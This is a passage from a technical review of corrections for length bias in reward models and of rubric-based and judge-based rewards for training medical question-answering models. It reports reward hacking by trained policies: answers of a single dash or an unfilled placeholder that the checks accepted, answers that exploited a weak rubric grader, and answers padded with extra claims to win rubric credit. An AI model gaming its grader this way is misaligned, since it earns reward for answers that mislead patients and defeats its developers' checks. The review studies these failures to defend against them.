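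Xu and colleagues credit a combination of changes, including length balancing and the loss for tied pairs, with better judgment on moderately difficult pairs and multi-turn conversations. The combined result doesn't show how much length balancing contributed.

### Adding a second model that absorbs length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two reward models together and then discard one. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The second has 560 million and receives text with random noise added, which obscures the meaning but not the length. Multiplying the two models' scores is the same as adding their logarithms:

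combined score = softmax(log main score + log second score)

Training fits the combined score of the main and second models to human preferences. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of pairs and the second model has already learned to give it an 80% chance of winning. The size of each update is proportional to the probability still given to the losing answer. A pair won by the longer answer therefore pushes the main model towards length with a strength of 0.2, and a pair won by the shorter answer pushes it away with a strength of 0.8. Pairs of the first kind are four times as common, so the pushes cancel and training does not teach the main model to score answers by length. After training, the main model alone supplies the reward.

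In one experiment, the average answer length was 513 before reinforcement learning, 689 after training with an ordinary reward model and 586 after training with the corrected one. (The unit is probably characters, because answers could not exceed 512 tokens.) The correction removed about 59% of the increase. Human judges also preferred the corrected policy, which won 57.5% of comparisons when ties counted as half a win. But the correlation between length and score only fell from 0.18 to 0.14.

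The second model has to be weak, because discarding a stronger one would also discard some of what it had learned about quality. With 560 million parameters, the second model picked the preferred answer in 56.4% of pairs, about as often as expected from a rule based on length. With 7.1 billion, it picked the preferred answer in 66.7% of pairs, so it must have learned about quality as well as length.

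Shen and colleagues used general conversations, not medical ones. Their method could be adapted to a reference-based reward model by having the second model estimate the probability of a "true" label from the answer's length alone.

### Fitting a curve to the bias

Both the strength and the direction of the bias can change as answers get longer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore fit a curve instead of assuming a straight line. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. A small network that receives only the length of an answer then learns to predict the reward. After that, training alternates between two steps, switching every eight updates:

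fitting step: maximise |correlation(reward, curve(length))|
correction step: minimise preference loss + |correlation(reward, curve(length))|

The fitting step estimates the part of the reward that is predictable from length, and the correction step removes it while preserving the reward model's ability to choose the better answer. In the published example, the reward rose almost linearly with length up to 100 tokens, then flattened or fell slightly. A fixed deduction per token that suits short answers would therefore penalise long ones too heavily.

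Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested the reward models separately on pairs where the better answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter, a comparison that the UltraMedical test does not allow. They also used each reward model to label pairs for direct preference optimization. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Correction | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter | Accuracy, all pairs | Tokens per answer after training |
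|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 254 |
| Fixed deduction per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 227 |
| ODIN (separate outputs for length and quality) | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 174 |

The fitted curve reduced the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8 but barely changed overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of length bias because the better answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs, which favours a model that prefers long answers. The policy trained with the fitted curve also wrote the shortest answers and had the highest win rate as judged by GPT-4, before and after a statistical adjustment for length.

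All of this work used general chat data. The correlation in the formula also combines answers to different questions, so a question that needs a long answer could count as evidence of bias.

### Making scores similar at every length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from causal reasoning. If length has no effect on quality, changing only the length of an answer should not change its reward. Such pairs of answers are hard to obtain, so they enforce a weaker condition, which is that the rewards should be independent of length. They divide the training answers into length groups and add a penalty to the loss:

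loss = preference loss + λ × sum of MMD(rewards in one group, rewards in another) over all pairs of groups

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the groups towards the same reward distribution.

Wang and colleagues tested this on general instructions with Llama 3 8B. In their plots, policies trained with the regularised reward models generally beat the starting policy more often than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. As λ increased, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. If λ is too high, the method could plausibly create a bias towards short answers, like the one Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models.

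### Correcting a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer turns that list into a score. They take h for verbose and concise versions of correct answers and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from every answer before computing the score:

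corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The table shows the effect of the correction on the five reward models from the mathematics experiment. The gap is a model's accuracy when the correct answer is verbose minus its accuracy when the correct answer is concise, so an unbiased model would have a gap of zero. For the last two columns, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers. The chat column gives the length-adjusted win rate of the corrected model's picks against the original model's.

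| Reward model | Gap before | Gap after | Chat win rate | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 54.4% | +3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 51.8% | −0.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 51.7% | 0.0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 51.5% | +0.2 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 46.2% | −0.2 |

The correction didn't help every model. For Skywork Llama, the improvement on verbose answers was too small to be statistically significant. For AllenAI Llama, the correction closed most of the gap in mathematics but led to worse picks in chat. Mean accuracy in picking mathematics answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of DeBERTa. DeBERTa lost its preference for long answers but still chose the correct answer over the wrong one less than half the time, because removing a bias can't give a reward model the information it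 needs to identify correct answers.

The chat result may reflect how the researchers found the direction to remove. For mathematics they compared two versions of the same correct answer, but for chat they compared the two longest of 64 answers with the two shortest, which could differ in content as well as length. Removing the chat direction could therefore remove useful information, and a medical version built from ordinary answers would run the same risk.

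A simpler correction subtracts the average reward of answers of similar length:

corrected reward = reward − average reward at about the same length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) extends this with a locally fitted line and reports an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, a general benchmark. Fein and colleagues found that it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 over all chat answers, but that among answers to the same question the strength was 0.10 without calibration and 0.116 with it. The second result matters more for training with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question.

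For medical answers, Xu and colleagues average only the 20 lowest token log-probabilities, because summing the log-probabilities of all tokens penalises long answers. This average still depends somewhat on length, since the 20 lowest values cover half of a 40-token answer but only 5% of a 400-token one.

In a test of eight versions of the scoring model, the unweighted average accuracy was 62.2% for the sum of token values, 61.5% for the 20 lowest values, and 55.7% for the mean of all tokens. The mean was the least accurate even though it removes the effect of adding up more tokens. Medical annotators tended to prefer short answers when judging correctness, so the sum may have gained accuracy by penalizing length. The test can't show whether the short answers were more correct or the annotators were biased.

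### Penalising length while the policy trains

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty from each reward:

penalised reward = reward − c × length

Choosing c is difficult with GRPO. In the earlier group of four correct answers, the longest scores 0.97 and the others 0.96. If the longest has 50 extra tokens, c = 0.0002 cancels the difference exactly and the policy learns nothing from the group. With c = 0.001, the longest answer falls 0.04 below the others and receives an advantage of −1.73. When answers are otherwise tied, a small penalty can thus replace a bias towards length with an equally strong bias towards brevity, which continues until shorter answers lose reward for some other reason.

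A penalty that applies only near a maximum length avoids this problem but does not affect most answers. In the medical runs by Qiu and colleagues, the penalty began at 960 tokens but answers averaged 368, so it could have little effect on their length.

A KL penalty can also limit length indirectly. When Shen and colleagues trained a policy to summarise online posts, the average summary length was 51 with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and 220 with no KL penalty. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries in 58% of comparisons. But a KL penalty also limits useful changes to the policy, and this result comes from a task where brevity is desirable.

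### When length carries medical content

The main objection to these corrections is that longer medical answers are often better. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for back pain. A short answer might only recommend taking it with food. A longer one might add that people with a stomach ulcer or kidney disease should avoid it, and that numbness around the groin or loss of bladder control needs emergency care. If developers force the reward to be independent of length, it may not reflect the full value of those warnings.

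Zhao, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reasons to prefer more detailed answers, and that some users explicitly ask for them. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose 200 medical answers divide as follows:

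| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 70 | 30 |
| Bad | 30 | 70 |

If 70% of long answers and 30% of short answers are good, a perfect reward model that gives good answers 1 and bad answers 0 will give long answers an average of 0.7 and short ones 0.3. The basic method of Wang and colleagues would penalise this difference, even though every reward is correct.

The conditional version avoids this by comparing lengths separately within preferred answers and within rejected ones. In the example, every good answer scores 1 and every bad answer scores 0 at both lengths, so the perfect model is not penalized.

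Wang and colleagues tested both versions on a different bias, in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the basic correction and 19.8% with the conditional one. But when they corrected a bias in classifying film reviews, the conditional version lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned the biased topic from 72–76% to 56–61%, while the basic version raised it to 86–89%. Conditioning on the label can therefore also remove useful information.

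The conditional version also relies on accurate labels. If annotators prefer long answers regardless of quality, a reward model can learn that preference and still satisfy the condition.

Bu and colleagues make the correction depend on the question instead. Their method adjusts the reward after analysing the prompt. In outline, such a reward could be written as

reward = quality score + w(question) × length score

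with w close to zero for a question about the name of a drug and higher for one about care after an operation. This equation is only an illustration of the idea. Bu and colleagues report less unnecessary verbosity and better responses overall, but they present the method as a general one, not a medical one. In medicine, the prompt analysis would have to recognise when a short question needs a long answer, as with the ibuprofen question.

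Xu and colleagues score correctness and usefulness separately, with completeness as one part of usefulness. This lets developers adjust the correctness score for length while the completeness score still rewards a relevant warning. The rewards are later added together, so their weights determine how much extra text a policy can write before its total reward stops rising. Some criteria also favour length directly. For example, Xu and colleagues define presentation quality as including introductory and concluding summaries, which a two-sentence answer can hardly provide.

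Longer answers are sometimes better because of their content. Balancing the training pairs by length is less vulnerable to this objection than forcing the rewards to be independent of length. With balanced pairs, the reward model gains no advantage from using length to predict which answer is preferred, but it can still give a long answer a higher score if it learns to recognise the content that makes it better.

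### An experiment to isolate length

Before correcting a reference-based reward model, developers need to check whether it has a length bias, which they can do by giving it the same medical content at several lengths. Fein and colleagues' mathematics test provides a template. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee correct a reward model using generated pairs of answers designed to separate content from verbosity. Similar pairs could also be used to test for length bias.

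A medical version could start with 500 questions that have short reference answers. For each question, the researchers would write one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, such as "warfarin" where the reference is "heparin". They would then expand both to about 25, 100 and 400 words by restating the case and the conclusion. The longer versions must not introduce new medical claims or alternative diagnoses. Doctors would need to check this, because a language model asked to lengthen an answer can easily add a fact or an error.

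The reward model would then score every version against the same reference. If it accepted more of the wrong answers as they grew longer, length would be causing false positives. If it rejected more of the correct ones, length would be causing false negatives. Each answer is compared with other versions of itself, so 500 questions would be enough to detect fairly small effects. For example, if lengthening the wrong answers caused the model to accept 20 it had previously rejected and reject 5 it had previously accepted, the false-positive rate would rise by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.

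The researchers should also record the probability the model assigns to each verdict. A model that accepts every correct answer can still score the longer versions slightly higher, and GRPO would magnify that difference if the scores were used as the reward.

The results would be more useful if the researchers tested RM-7B, which receives only the last line of an answer, with extra text on that line and with extra text before it. They should also compare neutral padding with a relevant warning of the same length. A reference-based model might give both the same score if the reference mentions no warning. In that case, correcting its length bias would not teach the policy to include warnings, and developers would need fuller reference answers or a separate score for completeness.

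## Rubrics and prompted judges as substitutes

A prompted judge needs no labelled training examples, but each question still needs a reference answer or a list of criteria. Policies have learned to exploit these judges too, and a rubric can push a policy towards long answers even when the grader applies every criterion correctly.

### Partial credit from a prompted judge

*CURE-Med* trains policies on medical questions in 13 languages. Besides giving partial credit for accuracy, GPT-4.1 checks whether each answer is in the language of the question. A program checks the format. The reward is

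reward = 0.65 × accuracy + 0.30 × language + 0.05 × format

An otherwise perfect answer in the wrong language earns 0.70, which an answer in the right language can match with an accuracy score of only 0.54.

Partial credit lets the policy learn from a question even when every answer in the group falls short. However, the judge's instructions define only the top of the scale, for answers that are clinically sound and equivalent in meaning to the reference. They give GPT-4.1 no criteria for scores such as 0.4 or 0.8, and GRPO can magnify any arbitrary differences between scores.

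The ablation in *CURE-Med* compares stages of training rather than rewards. The 7B policy answered 29.6% of test questions correctly at the start, 50.0% after fine-tuning on worked examples and 54.4% after reinforcement learning. Across five model sizes, reinforcement learning added between 1.8 and 5.4 points. No run replaced partial credit with a yes-or-no verdict, or GPT-4.1 with another judge, so the results don't show how much either contributed. GPT-4o graded the tests, and it may share some of GPT-4.1's biases because OpenAI built both.

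### A yes-or-no judge combined with other rewards

In *MediX-R1*, Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) varied the reward. They trained policies on 51,335 questions about medical images, using four checks that each return 1 or 0.

| Check | Condition for a score of 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen3-4B decides that the answer matches the reference | 0.5175 |
| Embedding | The embeddings of the answer and the reference have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | 0.3375 |
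| Format | The reasoning and the answer are in the required tags | 0.10 |
| Modality | The policy correctly names the type of image, such as an X-ray | 0.045 |

The next table shows average test scores for policies trained with different combinations. Every trained policy also had the format reward.

| Reward | Text questions | Image questions | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.570 |
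| String match | 0.660 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Embedding | 0.640 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Judge | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
| Judge and embedding | 0.686 | 0.410 | 0.589 |
| Judge, embedding and modality | 0.687 | 0.431 | 0.597 |

The judge alone barely improved on the untrained model overall and slightly lowered its score on text questions. Combining the judge with other checks worked better, but the differences are small. Changing the relative weights of the judge and the embedding check moved the average by up to 0.010, more than the 0.008 gained by adding the modality check. The researchers chose the weights on the same tests, which favours the combinations.

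The table uses versions of each policy saved before reward hacking began, so it leaves out the later damage. In one case, the policy answered with a single dash, and the embedding check accepted it as a match for "renal artery". In another, the policy wrote a sentence with an unfilled placeholder instead of the organ, and the judge accepted it as a match for "lung". Qwen3-4B also accepted placeholders as the judge in the science runs of Chen, Lin and colleagues.

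The published code now stops the dash by giving one-character answers no credit for accuracy, but the placeholder is harder to stop. If it passes the judge, format and modality checks but fails the embedding check, it scores 0.66. A correct answer that passes every check scores 1, while an honest wrong answer in the right format scores only about 0.15. On a question that the policy can't answer, the placeholder would therefore still get a higher combined reward than an honest attempt. Mullappilly and colleagues nevertheless report steadier training with all four checks than with the judge or the embedding check alone.

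Qwen3-14B, from the same model family as the training judge, graded the tests. Replacing it with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 mini changed the results by at most 0.005, so the shared family probably matters little here.

### How a rubric scores an answer

A rubric replaces the single verdict with a separate verdict on each of several criteria. Suppose a patient asks why her haemoglobin has fallen during a healthy pregnancy. The first criterion below comes from an example in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The other criteria and both answers are illustrations.

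| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood | Correct | Correct |
| A mild fall is normal | Correct | Correct |
| Iron deficiency is a common cause of true anaemia in pregnancy | Missing | Wrong, blames a lack of vitamin C |
| The patient should discuss the result with her doctor or midwife | Missing | Missing |

Binary marking counts the criteria that an answer satisfies, so both answers score 2/4, or 0.5. Zhu and colleagues instead use three verdicts in ConRub-Med:

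reward = (number correct − number wrong) / number of criteria

Answer A still scores 0.5, but answer B drops to 0.25.

If a claim about one criterion is right with probability p, adding it to an answer marked on n criteria changes the expected reward by p/n under binary marking, so guessing never lowers the expected reward. With three verdicts, the change is (2p − 1)/n, so a guess raises the expected reward only if it is right more than half the time. The three-verdict rule still gives every criterion the same weight, so a wrong dose lowers the reward by the same amount as a wrong figure for how common a disease is.

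### Rubrics from three models

To build the rubrics, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question, using a reference answer where one was available. DeepSeek-V4-Pro removed faulty criteria and grouped those with the same meaning. Zhu and colleagues kept only criteria that all three models had proposed, up to ten per question, and added two general ones, for factual correctness and appropriateness. The final set has 5,166 questions and 49,046 question-specific criteria.

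Two medical experts compared some of these rubrics with rubrics from a single model on 17 questions, without knowing which was which. They rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of the single-model criteria. Nearly all the criteria in both sets were medically valid, so requiring agreement mainly removed irrelevant criteria.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The full method adds a tie-breaker for groups in which all eight answers have the same reward. The judge compares the answers in pairs, in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times.

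| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Average of six medical tests | Tokens per answer late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 45.98 | – |
| Binary marking | 32.71 | 49.26 | 5,223 |
| Three verdicts | 36.40 | 51.51 | 4,738 |
| Three verdicts and tie-breaker | 38.98 | 51.76 | 4,481 |

Binary marking produced higher training rewards than marking with three verdicts (0.780 to 0.802, compared with 0.751 to 0.753) but a lower medical average. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with reward hacking, in which the policy earns credit by mentioning more things. However, the two rewards are on different scales, which could account for the whole gap in reward. An answer that gets 80% of its criteria right, misses 15% and gets 5% wrong earns 0.80 under binary marking and 0.75 with three verdicts.

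The answer lengths are better evidence. The policy wrote less when wrong claims lost credit, as one would expect if some of the extra text had been guesswork. But even the full method's answers average 4,481 tokens, or more than 3,000 English words. The length penalty starts only at 6,144 tokens, so it doesn't affect a typical answer.

The medical average also needs careful interpretation because HealthBench-Hard, the only one of the six tests that uses rubrics, accounts for about 94% of the full method's gain over the untrained model. The average gain on the other five is only 0.4 points. The training clearly taught the policy to satisfy rubrics, including ones it had not been trained on, but there is little sign that it learned more medicine.

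The tie-breaker reportedly changed the medical average by 0.25 points but raised the score on an instruction-following test from 44.4 to 74.7. The size of that gain is puzzling because only 120 comparisons produced a usable preference, and they affected 90 of 15,456 groups. Each method had only one training run, so much of the difference could come from chance.

### Policies that exploit the grader

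Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often a policy earns credit it doesn't deserve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the grader's verdicts but did not influence training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it:

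exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the grader credits 100 new criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 18 of them, the rate is 18%. The table also gives scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors.

| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
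| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench at the start, peak and end of medical training | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. After peaking, the HealthBench score lost about 19% of its earlier gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

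The strong grader's 15–21% rate during training may not reflect exploitation. Before training, the policy satisfied about 29% of the rubric by weight. The strong grader wrongly credits 4.8% of medical criteria and wrongly rejects 3.2%, so it would credit about 31%, and roughly 16% of those credits would be wrong, which is close to the rate during training. For the weak grader, the same calculation predicts that about 31% of credits would be wrong, far below the 65% it reached. The strong grader was therefore making roughly its usual number of mistakes, while the policy had learned to produce answers that the weak grader misjudged.

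Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. The criterion on plasma volume can illustrate each one:

- **Accepting part of a criterion.** The answer mentions that plasma volume rises but leaves out that this dilutes the blood. Such cases made up 36.0% of the wrong credits.
- **Filling in what the answer leaves unsaid.** The answer mentions only dilution, and the grader assumes the rest (34.6%).
- **Matching the topic instead of the claim.** The answer mentions that pregnancy affects the blood (29.4%).

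Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and they compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If training works, the gap shrinks, because the policy increasingly writes such answers without being given the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked. This check can reveal a bad grader but not a bad rubric, because the rubric itself is the target.

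### When the rubric rewards length

A policy's answers can also truly satisfy a rubric and still get worse overall. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

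Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to how the rubrics assign weight. About 90.2% of the weight is for including something, such as a fact or a recommendation to see a doctor, and only 8.6% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, but met slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding problems. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

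Such a rubric works much like the containment rule, because each additional statement is another chance to earn credit. The corrections for length bias in a reward model would not remove this incentive, since the criteria themselves reward longer answers. A better rubric would need to give errors more weight, but it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

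The judges' preference for the untrained policy is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. On HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions, and the score on the doctors' rubrics rose. Factual correctness fell on both sets.

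### What the substitutes cost

These methods need no labelled sets of question, answer and reference to train a scorer, but they move the work elsewhere.

| Study | What each question needs | What scores each answer |
|---|---|---|
| *CURE-Med* | A reference answer from GPT-4o, checked by people | GPT-4.1, through a paid service |
| Mullappilly and colleagues | A reference answer from an existing dataset | Qwen3-4B and an embedding model |
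| Zhu and colleagues | 6 to 12 criteria, mostly from three models and a reviewer | Qwen3-32B |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Criteria from an existing collection | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B |

Developers write the criteria once, but the judge runs at every step. In the ConRub-Med run, the judge occupied four of the eight chips and graded about 124,000 answers. At 5,000 tokens per judgment, this grading would take about 88 hours on one A100 by the estimate used earlier for trained scorers, compared with 19 hours for a 7B model.

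At that length, training a small scorer could save computing time within a single run. By the same estimate, having the 32B judge label 20,000 answers and fine-tuning a 7B model on them would take about 24 hours, while using the smaller scorer would save 69 hours. *CURE-Med* also suggests replacing its paid judge with smaller open models trained for the task, which would mean building a reward model. None of the four studies compares its judge with a trained reward model on the same policy and questions, so it is unclear whether the saving in labels lowers quality.

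A smaller, cheaper judge can be nearly as accurate as a large one. On the medical criteria, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel 90.4% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the version six times its size. But Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed only 61.9% of the time, because it wrongly credited more than a third of the criteria. Developers therefore have to test a judge on their own material before training with it.

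### Errors that remain

Grading with a detailed rubric can still miss an obvious mistake. One question in the ConRub-Med data asked for a radiation dose rate, and a criterion gave the required value as 2.14 millirem per hour. One answer reached the right number but then multiplied it by 3,600, as if it were a rate per second, giving 7,690. Qwen3-32B marked all seven criteria as met, as it did for an answer without the error. The tie-breaker picked the right answer with the two in either order, but it runs only when all eight rewards are identical.

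If all three rubric-writing models share a misconception, it can become a criterion, and the policy then loses credit for giving correct information. If no specific criterion covers a false claim, the claim can affect only the general criterion for correctness. Once an answer has failed that criterion, further errors of this kind don't lower its score.

It is also unclear how many of the credits the panel rejected were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using a score that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100, the strong grader 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The strong grader matched the experts about as well as the models checking it did, so when they disagreed, either could have been right.
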